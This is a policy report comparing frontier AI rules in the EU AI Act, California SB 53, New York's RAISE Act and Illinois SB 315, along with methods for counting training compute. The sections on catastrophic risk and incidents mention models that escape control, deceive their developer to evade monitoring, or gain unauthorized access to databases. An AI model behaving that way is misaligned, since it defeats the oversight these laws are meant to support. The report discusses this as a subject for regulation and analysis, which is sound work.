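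Following the Code does not prove that a developer complies with the Act. Under Article 55, a developer is legally presumed to comply only if it follows a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, notes that the Commission had not yet requested one for general-purpose models. For now, developers can use the Code as evidence of compliance or show the Commission that they comply in some other adequate way.

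### What the 2026 amendments changed

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, mainly to postpone its rules on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. The notification rule and the duties in Article 55 did not change. An unofficial guide to the amendments, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, lists eleven changes, none of them to Articles 51 to 55.

Two smaller changes do affect developers of these models. The Commission lost its power to approve codes of practice through a formal legal act. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), explains in its recitals that such approval was unnecessary because the codes have limited legal effect. Developers can still rely on a code that has been assessed as adequate, as this one has.

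The other change is more relevant to hyperscalers because it concerns corporate groups. The AI Office already supervised products built on a general-purpose model when the same company developed both. It now also supervises them, with some exceptions, when the model and the product come from different companies within one undertaking, the EU's term for a single economic unit. If one Google subsidiary trained a model and another built an assistant on it, the AI Office would normally oversee both.

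The threshold may change. The Commission can adjust it through a delegated act, without new legislation, and lists 10^25 as "currently under review" on its web page about these obligations. The Commission's research service, JRC (2025), had already organized a group of experts to study how to classify models, and one of their six reports concerns compute thresholds. As of early December 2026, there is no public sign of a new threshold or revised guidelines.

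A higher threshold would exempt many smaller models from these duties. The hyperscalers' flagship models would probably still be covered unless the Commission set the threshold well above the American figure.

### Which models the Commission has listed

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. It sets no deadline for the list, and the Commission does not appear to have published it. The article also does not require the Commission to publish the notices it receives. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the Commission would not comment on which versions of the leading models were available in the EU.

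The AI Office seems to have its own view of which models belong in the systemic-risk class. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent its first formal questions to developers on August 24, 2026, with additional ones about Article 55 for developers of systemic-risk models. It must therefore have decided which recipients had such models, whether from their notices or by its own judgment. Huxiu, a Chinese business site, reports in *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) that more than 30 companies received questions, including Google. The Commission did not publish the full list of recipients either.

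A public list of models would be especially useful for checking hyperscalers. Researchers could compare it with the models that Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell in Europe, estimate the compute used to train any that were missing, and ask why they weren't listed. Without the list, only the Commission can make that comparison.

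## What does California's SB 53 require of a developer?

SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. They must also publish a report with each new model, tell the state about serious incidents, and send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Developers with less revenue have fewer duties, even if their models are just as large. The law does not require any developer to tell California that a training run is planned or under way.

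Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The law firm Goodwin's summary, *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), describes it as the country's first frontier AI safety legislation.

### The two tiers of developer

The Act defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is trained on broad data, produces general output and can adapt to many different tasks. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the Act's full text, which sets two tiers of developer.

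SB 53 defines a frontier developer as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". The definition counts computing power the developer intends to use as well as what it has already used, so a company can become a frontier developer on the first day of a training run.

A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control, such as a parent and its subsidiaries.

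Neither definition depends on who owns the computers. Google is the frontier developer if it trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations in its own data center. If a start-up rents the same chips from Google to train a similar model, the start-up is the frontier developer, and Google has no duties for that model. The only part of the Act about computing infrastructure concerns CalCompute, a proposed public cloud for researchers.

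| Subject | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | No duty | Publish it, follow it and review it every year |
| Report at release | Basic facts about the model | Basic facts and summaries of risk assessments |
| Risks from internal use | No duty | Send summaries to the state, normally every three months |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | The same |
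| False statements | Banned about catastrophic risk | Banned about catastrophic risk and the framework |

The Act also protects some whistleblowers at both kinds of company, but its civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Most of these duties depend on the term "catastrophic risk". It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing over $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

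- **Helps with a weapon.** The model gives "expert-level assistance" in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for California legislators, compares this with a search engine. A search engine can lead somebody to facts about deadly pathogens, but a frontier model can combine those facts and guide the user through making one.
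- **Commits a serious offense by itself.** The model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. It must act with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". An attack in which a hacker directs the model at every step may therefore fall outside this category.
- **Escapes control.** The model evades the control of its developer or user.

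The single-incident rule excludes harm that builds up gradually. If criminals used a model for 200 unrelated thefts of $10 million each, the total would be $2 billion, but each theft would fall far below the threshold. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government and information that people could find in much the same form outside a foundation model.

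Under the Act, a catastrophic risk can come from developing, storing or using a model as well as from deploying it. A model that Microsoft kept on its own servers and never sold could therefore pose such a risk.

### The frontier AI framework

A large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework on its website, describing how it approaches ten subjects:

1. building national standards, international standards and industry best practices into the framework;
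2. setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and testing whether a model has reached them;
3. reducing the risks that those tests reveal;
4. reviewing the tests and protections before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the protections;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new report;
7. protecting the weights of unreleased models from theft or tampering;
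8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. making sure, through its internal governance, that staff carry all this out;
10. managing catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

The Act does not limit how dangerous a model may be, specify which tests to run or define what result is good enough. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and that developers only have to explain whether and how they manage the risks. On that reading, a company could write under the fifth subject that it does not use outside assessors.

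However, the developer must comply with whatever framework it publishes. If Google's framework promised to test models for bioweapons knowledge before any extensive internal use, skipping the test would break the law. A vaguer promise would be harder to break, which gives companies a reason to avoid specifics.

Companies can also change their frameworks without an official's approval, even to weaken them. They must review their frameworks at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

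### The report at release

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report no later than the day it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Google could therefore give an outside laboratory early access for testing without having to publish a report.

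The basic report gives the developer's website, a way to contact the company, and the model's release date, supported languages, types of output (such as text or images), intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Most companies would include nearly all of this in a product announcement.

Large frontier developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, say how much outside evaluators were involved, and describe what else they did to follow the framework. They can put this in a system card, the technical document that many developers already publish with a new model.

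Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

### Summaries of risk from internal use

A large frontier developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. It must do this every three months unless it gives OES another reasonable schedule in writing. The OES page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to an online portal where developers can submit these summaries and incident reports confidentially.

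The duty covers "any assessment", so a company that made no assessment would have nothing to summarize. But the company must explain in its framework how it assesses internal use, and it must then follow that framework. Together the two duties should produce regular summaries, although the company decides how often it does assessments and how thorough they are.

An earlier version of the bill would have made more of this public. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says legislators switched to confidential summaries to address opponents' concerns. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups still objected, calling quarterly summaries unnecessary and warning that hackers or foreign governments might steal them from OES.

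### Critical safety incidents

All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents. The Act lists four kinds:

- **Stolen or altered weights.** Somebody gains access to a model's weights, changes them or copies them without authorization, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
- **A catastrophe.** A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- **Loss of control.** The developer loses control of a model, "causing death or bodily injury".
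- **Deception.** A model uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring. The deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and it does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

Only the last category can require a report before anyone is harmed. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of Google's best model, Google would not have to report the theft under the first category until it led to a death or injury. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, call this a high bar. They expect it to reduce companies' work, but warn that governments may learn too little to prevent later harm.

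That concern has become more pressing. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how California should carry out the Act, notes that models have since found unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. A developer might not have to report an intrusion that injured nobody and caused less than $1 billion in damage, unless the model had also deceived the developer in the way the Act describes.

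The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to OES. On the form, the developer gives the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the developer must still send OES the ordinary report afterward.

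Members of the public can report incidents too. OES must review the developers' reports and may review the public's. Starting in January 2027, it must give the governor and legislature an annual summary that does not identify the companies.

### False statements

A frontier developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer also may not make such a statement about whether it follows its framework. The Act exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

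SB 53's ban on false statements covers more than the required documents. If an executive of a large frontier developer told a newspaper that the company had tested whether a model could help someone make nerve agents, knowing that it had not, the statement could break the law. But the state would need evidence from inside the company to prove it.

### What a developer does not have to report

Suppose a hyperscaler already counts as a large frontier developer. In March it starts a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations in its own data center. Its engineers begin using the finished model in July, and it puts the model on sale in October.

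SB 53 does not require the company to notify California in March. A summary of risks from internal use might mention the model in the summer or fall, depending on when the company assesses those risks and which schedule it has chosen. The transparency report is due by the October release. Neither document has to give the number of operations, the type of chip or the location of the data center.

By contrast, the EU's notification rule would cover the March run if the company planned to sell the model in the EU. The proposal under the Defense Production Act would have covered both the run and the cluster. California gets more information about how the company manages risk than that proposal guaranteed, but less about what the company is building.

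The developer also does not need a license or any other government approval to train or release the model. It could publish an assessment that found a serious risk and still release the model, if its framework allowed this. Other laws on negligence or public safety might still apply.

### From SB 1047 to disclosure

The law could have been much stricter. Its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, had persuaded the legislature to pass SB 1047 in 2024. That bill applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it would have required:

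- safety protocols before training, including the ability to shut a model down completely;
- independent audits;
- checks by the operators of computing clusters on customers who might be training such a model.

It would also have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and created a state board to oversee the rules.

Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier AI safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. He argued that it could give the public a false sense of security because it covered only the largest models, when smaller, specialized ones might prove equally dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting. But he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and asked three academic and policy leaders to study what the state should do.

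Their working group published its findings in June 2025. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach. The state should draw on developers' expertise because they know the most about their own models, but outsiders should be able to check what they say. The report's examples include tobacco and oil companies, whose internal research revealed dangers that they did not fully share with the public.

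The group also had evidence that developers disclosed too little. In a 2024 index of transparency, 14 leading companies scored an average of 47% for information about risks and 31% for information about measures to reduce them.

Wiener rewrote SB 53 around these recommendations in July 2025, as his office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* describes. Legislators then narrowed the bill before final passage by removing a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, raising the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, and limiting several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

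The final law also departs from the working group's advice on which developers to cover. Bommasani and colleagues cautioned against using training compute alone. They also cautioned against ordinary measures of company size, because small firms such as China's DeepSeek can build influential models. SB 53 combines compute with revenue, though the Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions each year.

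The group argued for compute thresholds partly because the data center's operator may be able to verify a developer's compute figure. When a hyperscaler trains on its own machines, it is both developer and operator, so that check would not be independent.

### Whether disclosure is a good place to start

Supporters of SB 53 argue that lawmakers do not yet know enough to set detailed safety standards. Acting too early could lock in rules that do not work, but a disaster could happen while lawmakers wait for proof. Ziosi presents disclosure as a way out, because it produces the evidence that later rules will need. The Carnegie report is a sympathetic source, since its lead writer also helped write the California Report, but it too concludes that the state needs stronger independent assessment and better information about serious incidents.

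Anthropic supported the bill for a more commercial reason. It told legislators that developers might cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete, and that a legal duty would stop them from gaining an advantage that way.

Critics say the law mostly turns voluntary practice into a legal duty. According to the Act's findings, the major developers were already publishing frameworks, and Anthropic wrote that the requirements would formalize what it and many competitors already did. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the bill's safety and liability provisions. KQED made a similar point in its headline, *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

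The critics are largely right about the content of the duties, but the duties are now compulsory. Before 2026, a large developer could quietly drop or ignore its framework. Now it must publish and explain any material change, and it breaks the law if it does not follow the current version. The Act is much less help in judging whether the framework is adequate or whether the company's account of its tests is true.

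California has begun to restore some of the verification that legislators took out. On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed two laws on AI audits, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). One, SB 813, sets up a system for approving independent organizations to assess AI models. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, describes the system as voluntary and gives January 1 as its start date. Nine days later, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations, according to Kuang's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). SB 53 still lets a hyperscaler train, test and release a frontier model without any outside assessment, unless the company has promised one in its own framework.

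## What do New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law add?

New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. It also makes the largest developers register with a new state office, which can write further rules. Illinois has a similar deadline and registration requirement, and from 2028 it will require a yearly outside audit. Both laws otherwise follow California's SB 53 closely. They start on January 1, 2027, though Illinois delays some duties by a year.

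Like SB 53, the two laws apply to whoever trains the model, whether on rented or owned machines. Between them, they add a register and an audit, which matter for hyperscalers because both can work without a separate cloud supplier.

### From the 2025 bill to the final RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* reports that Governor Kathy Hochul thought it would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She signed it on December 19, 2025, on the condition that legislators pass agreed changes, according to the law firm Davis Polk. She signed those changes on March 27, 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

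The amendment repealed and replaced the original text, so accounts of the law from 2025 are unreliable. The June bill covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). The final Act uses California's revenue test of $500 million for its heavier duties, so a well-funded start-up with few sales can avoid them but a hyperscaler cannot.

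The final text also drops the bill's strictest rule, which Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements* (2025) describes as a ban on deploying any model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The National Law Review summarized an earlier text that protected whistleblowers and listed the theft of model weights as a safety incident. The final Act has no whistleblower section, and it counts a theft as a safety incident only if someone dies or is injured as a result.

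### When the 72 hours begin

The final text is in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of either of two events:

- it determines that an incident has occurred;
- it learns enough facts to support a reasonable belief that one has occurred.

The second event prevents a company from gaining time by delaying its own formal determination. If Microsoft's engineers found logs on a Friday evening that supported such a belief, the report would be due on Monday evening, even if the company's lawyers were still arguing about the definition. The Act joins the two events with "or" and does not specify which one sets the deadline. A court would probably apply whichever came first, because the second event would be pointless if a developer could always wait for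 its formal determination.

Three days is not long to investigate a model's behavior. The Act allows for this by letting the developer amend its report later.

Developers will have to report incidents to New York sooner than to California, but they will not have to report more kinds of incident, because both states define an incident the same way.

### The new office and its power to make rules

The RAISE Act creates an office inside New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the department has been a leader in cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade and may want a similar role in AI.

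The office can adopt rules "as needed" to implement the Act. It may also consider requiring more reports or publications if they would help safety and transparency. The Act gives an open-ended list of examples, including information gathered after an incident and copies of developers' frameworks. California's law gives its emergency services office no comparable general power.

This power could matter a good deal for companies that train on their own machines. The Act does not require developers to report the compute used in a training run or to give notice before a run begins, but the office might try to require both by rule. Developers could object that the legislature would have written such a large duty into the Act if it had wanted one. The outcome would depend on how broadly a court read the Act's purpose.

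Two smaller differences also put New York officials in a stronger position. A large developer that wants to send its summaries of internal risk less often than every three months needs the office's agreement, whereas in California it can set another reasonable schedule by written notice. New York also requires the safety framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each of the ten subjects, while California asks how the developer "approaches" them. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the two framework requirements identical, but New York's wording gives officials a better argument against a vague framework.

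### The register of large developers

No large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. The statement lists the company's business names, the addresses of its headquarters and New York offices, and three people officials can contact. The developer must renew it every two years, and sooner if ownership of the model or any reported information changes materially.

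The statement also covers ownership. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the developer must name everyone who holds a stake of 5% or more, or has held one in the past five years. If the parent is publicly traded, the developer has to name only holders of 50% or more. Google would therefore have to name its parent, Alphabet, and probably nobody else. A private start-up would have to name any cloud company that owned at least 5% of it, so its statement could reveal more about a hyperscaler.

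The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed, but it must leave out their contact details. The Act does not specify whether the list will show owners.

A company can be on this list without releasing a model. It becomes a frontier developer when it starts training, and the duty to file covers developing and operating a model as well as deploying one. For example, a Manhattan trading firm with $2 billion in revenue might train a general-purpose model above the threshold solely for its own analysts. It would have to register, and the public could learn that a company with no AI products had built a frontier model.

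The register adds less information about Google, Microsoft or Amazon because it lists companies, not models. Once Google has filed, a new training run changes none of the names, addresses, owners or contacts it reported, so Google has nothing to update. The office decides what else the form must contain, so it could partly fix this without a new law, for example by asking each company to list its frontier models, including unreleased ones.

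### Where the RAISE Act applies

The RAISE Act covers a frontier model only if it is developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. Morrison Foerster notes that California's SB 53 has no such express limit and may therefore reach developers outside the state.

New York's territorial limit makes little difference for a model on sale. If New Yorkers can use the model, the developer has deployed it there, even if every chip that trained it is in Iowa. The limit is harder to apply to an unreleased model. Google could train one in Iowa and let only its own staff use it, but if researchers in its New York office worked on the training or used the finished model, part of the development or operation arguably took place in the state. The Act defines neither term. The state office would have to ask the hyperscaler where its staff had worked on the model.

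The RAISE Act exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York when they do academic research on AI, along with Empire AI, a state-supported research computing consortium. It does not exempt companies' research laboratories.

Companies that only host or use other developers' models are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. However, one clause allows penalties against "any person" who operates a "large frontier model" without a current statement, and the Act never defines "large frontier model". Read alone, the clause might cover a cloud company that runs a start-up's model for customers. But only large frontier developers have to file a statement, so Davis Wright Tremaine's reading is probably right.

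### What New York had set up by December 2026

New York has set up the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), and developers can already register. On September 21, 2026, Spangler (2026) reported the office's first full-time hire in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. According to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026), the hire is Marc Gilman, the deputy director for the RAISE Act, and financial services staff were already working on the law.

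DIGIT opened its registration portal on November 10, and large developers have until January 1 to use it, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit a week later and was still hiring for it. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that the state's announcement did not name any company the law covers.

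There is no public sign that the department has proposed rules under the Act, so developers will probably begin with only the statute and the registration form.

StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposed second version of the Act that would give regulators more authority to examine how companies develop models, require audits by state-licensed firms and potentially limit the computing power that AI companies use. The current Act does not restrict computing power, and such a limit would affect hyperscalers directly.

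### What Illinois enacted

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). It is now Public Act 104-0538. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) considers the three state laws very similar in scope and substance, apart from the Illinois audit.

According to Wilson Sonsini, most of the Illinois law, including incident reporting and registration, takes effect on January 1, 2027. The duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor start on January 1, 2028. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that legislators moved that date back from 2027 when they amended the bill. The delay to the framework requirement will have little effect on the hyperscalers, because California already requires a framework.

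Much of the rest of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* resembles New York's Act. Large developers must file a similar disclosure statement, but they must renew it every year. They also pay a share of the costs, and the state publishes a list of those that have filed. If a company appeared on only one of the two states' lists, people would at least have reason to ask why.

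Under the Illinois law, developers report incidents to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. The 72-hour deadline starts only when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, which avoids the ambiguity in New York's two triggers.

Differences in the Illinois law's wording could affect what the state learns about unreleased models. California and New York expressly count the computing power that a developer intends to use. Illinois does not, so a company in the middle of its first large training run could argue that it is not yet a frontier developer. Google could not use this argument if it had already trained a model above the threshold. Illinois also does not count sharing a model with outsiders as deployment if the sharing is mainly for research. A hyperscaler could therefore give a university early access and publish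 no transparency report until the general release.

Like California, and unlike New York, Illinois protects whistleblowers. Large developers must give staff who work on safety incidents an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company, with monthly updates on what it has done about them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also notes that the law bars local rules, so Chicago, for instance, cannot regulate frontier models itself.

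### How the Illinois audit will work

From 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the main safety and transparency duties. These include the duties concerning its framework, reports on new models and summaries of internal risk, and the ban on false statements. A company that later becomes a large frontier developer has 90 days before the audit duty begins.

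The auditor must have experience with people who understand the safety of frontier models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie payment to the audit's result. But the developer still chooses and pays its auditor. The Act also does not define "financial interest", which could be awkward for hyperscalers because many firms buy their cloud services or hold their shares.

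The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of its published documents. To protect its secrets, the developer can make the auditor read the materials on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking. The auditor then writes a signed report on whether the developer has substantially complied, any material deviations, and the quality of its internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The agency and the attorney general also receive the redacted copy, but the Act gives them no clear right to the full report.

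An audit could uncover a broken promise that California would probably discover only through a whistleblower or an investigation. If Google promised in its framework to test every model for bioweapons knowledge before extensive internal use, the auditor could ask for the test records. If one were missing and the deviation was material, the auditor would have to report it, and Google would have to publish the finding, subject to permitted redactions.

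The audit measures compliance, though, not whether a model is safe. The auditor does not have to repeat the company's tests or decide whether its risk thresholds are sensible. A vague framework makes the audit easier to pass, so the audit may strengthen developers' existing incentive to promise little. The required assessment of internal controls limits this effect somewhat, because it applies however vague the framework is.

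The audit could also provide some of the outside scrutiny that is missing when a hyperscaler supplies its own computers. An auditor checking that every new frontier model had a transparency report would need to know which models had passed 10^26 operations, and so would have a good reason to ask for compute records. But the Act does not list those records, and a developer might answer that its own list of frontier models was enough.

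Illinois would accept compliance with a federal law in place of its own Act only if that law required equivalent audits, and no federal law currently does. New York's office can also recognize federal rules, but only for incident reports.

### Where the three laws differ

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit in 2028 |
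| Usual incident deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Register of large developers | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
| General rulemaking power | No | Yes | None in the Act |
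| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Express territorial limit | No | Models at least partly in New York | For registration only |

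## How is training compute counted when a company owns the machines?

A developer estimates its training compute from its own records and compares the result with the legal threshold. When Google trains a model in its own data center, for example, all the figures in the estimate come from Google.

The European Commission's guidelines give the most detailed instructions, with one method that starts from the chips and another that starts from the model. California's SB 53 does not explain how to measure training compute.

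### Counting from the chips

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

**training compute = number of chips × time in seconds × peak speed × utilization**

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip could perform each second if it never had to wait. Utilization is the average share of that speed the chip achieves. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer calculates each period separately and adds the results.

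If 15,000 chips each have a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, like Nvidia's H100, and run at 40% utilization, together they perform about 5.9 × 10^18 FLOP per second.

| Illustration | Time to pass 10^25 (EU) | Time to pass 10^26 (US) |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 chips | 19.5 days | 195 days |
| 100,000 chips | 2.9 days | 29 days |

Utilization is the hardest of the four numbers to determine. The Commission assumes 50% in its worked examples. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15% to 35% for the main stage of training on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections. They assume less for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for its successes, because the chips spend much of their time generating those attempts.

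A small change in utilization can decide whether a law applies. If the 15,000 chips run for 25 days at 40% utilization, they perform about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, and the developer has to notify the Commission. At 30%, they perform 9.6 × 10^24, and the developer does not have to.

Chips work faster when they store each number in fewer bits, and the guidelines count every operation equally, whatever its precision. A company could therefore cross the EU threshold sooner by using fewer bits, without buying more chips. Denain and Wu use a peak speed of 1.513 × 10^15 operations per second for 8-bit arithmetic on the H800, about 1.5 times the speed for the usual 16-bit arithmetic. At that speed and 40% utilization, 15,000 chips would pass the threshold in about 13 days.

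About 101,000 of these chips would meet the threshold for the cluster duty that the US proposed in 2024, which is a peak of 10^20 operations per second. The threshold doesn't depend on how long or how efficiently the chips run.

### Counting from the model

The architecture method multiplies the operations in one full training pass by the number of passes. For many large language models, there is a simple approximation:

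**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

A token is a small piece of text, such as a short word or part of a longer one. The 6 is the approximate number of operations the computer performs per parameter for each token, about two to make a prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

For a hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13), or 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is almost ten times the EU threshold but 4% short of the American one. If the developer then uses another 10^25 FLOP for reinforcement learning, the total reaches 1.06 × 10^26, and the model counts as a frontier model under California law.

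The approximation works for "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many recent models have a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only some of the parameters for each token. If the model in the example used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, its main training run would take about 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold. Somebody who knew only the model's total size would overestimate its training compute by a factor of ten.

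### The margin of error

A developer may use either method, or another one, if it believes that the true amount of compute is within 30% of the figure it reports. It must document its assumptions. The Commission allows this margin partly because developers may have to estimate compute before training ends.

A 30% error can matter a lot near a threshold. If a developer makes a good-faith estimate of 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the actual figure is 30% higher, the total is 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the EU threshold of 10^25. The developer should discover the error as it tracks its compute, but by then it may have missed the chance to notify the Commission before training.

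SB 53 has no margin for error in estimates of training compute. If a company estimated 9.6 × 10^25 operations and was 5% too low, its model would be over the 10^26 threshold, and the company would have a frontier model without knowing it.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, recommended that developers report the results of both methods, because a large difference between them would suggest a mistake or a false figure. The Commission asks for only one result in its guidelines.

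### What goes into the total

The Commission's general rule is that a developer should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. SB 53 counts the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". (Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specialized set of data.)

| Use of compute | EU guidelines | California SB 53 |
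|---|---|---|
| Main training run | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private training data | Counts | Not mentioned |
| Generating training data that anyone can access | Need not count | Not mentioned |
| Failed experiments | Need not count | Not mentioned |
| Safety tests | Need not count | Not mentioned |
| Training a larger model for distillation | Need not count | Not mentioned |

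The two laws could produce different totals for the same model. Developers increasingly train models on synthetic data, which other models generate. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts under the EU guidelines. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model and 2 × 10^25 to generate private data for it. The EU total is 1.1 × 10^26. In California, the developer could argue that generating data is not training, which would leave the total at 9 × 10^25 and the model outside SB 53.

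Experiments are a much larger omission. Developers try out many ideas before the final run, and the guidelines leave out compute that helps a model only through the lessons people learn from it. According to Denain and Wu, final training runs accounted for about 10% of what OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024. The share was 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two Chinese developers. Because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently, the final runs' share of operations may be somewhat higher than their share of spending.

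Leaving out failed experiments makes sense if the aim is to measure a particular model. But if a developer starts a new model from the weights of an abandoned run, the guidelines count the compute used to produce those weights. In California, a company that plans a run of 3 × 10^26 operations and abandons it after a week may still be a frontier developer, because SB 53 also counts intended compute.

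Distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one, leaves more room for avoidance. It usually takes much less compute than reaching the same ability from scratch, and the guidelines do not count the compute that went into the larger model. A hyperscaler could therefore use 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train a large model that it never sells, and 8 × 10^24 to make a smaller copy for the European market, including the compute used to generate the larger model's answers. The copy would be below the EU threshold.

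In California, the large model would make the company a frontier developer, but the copy would probably not be a frontier model, so the company could release it without a transparency report. Erben and colleagues warn that any definition of cumulative compute will encourage designs that satisfy the rule while defeating its purpose.

### Building on another company's model

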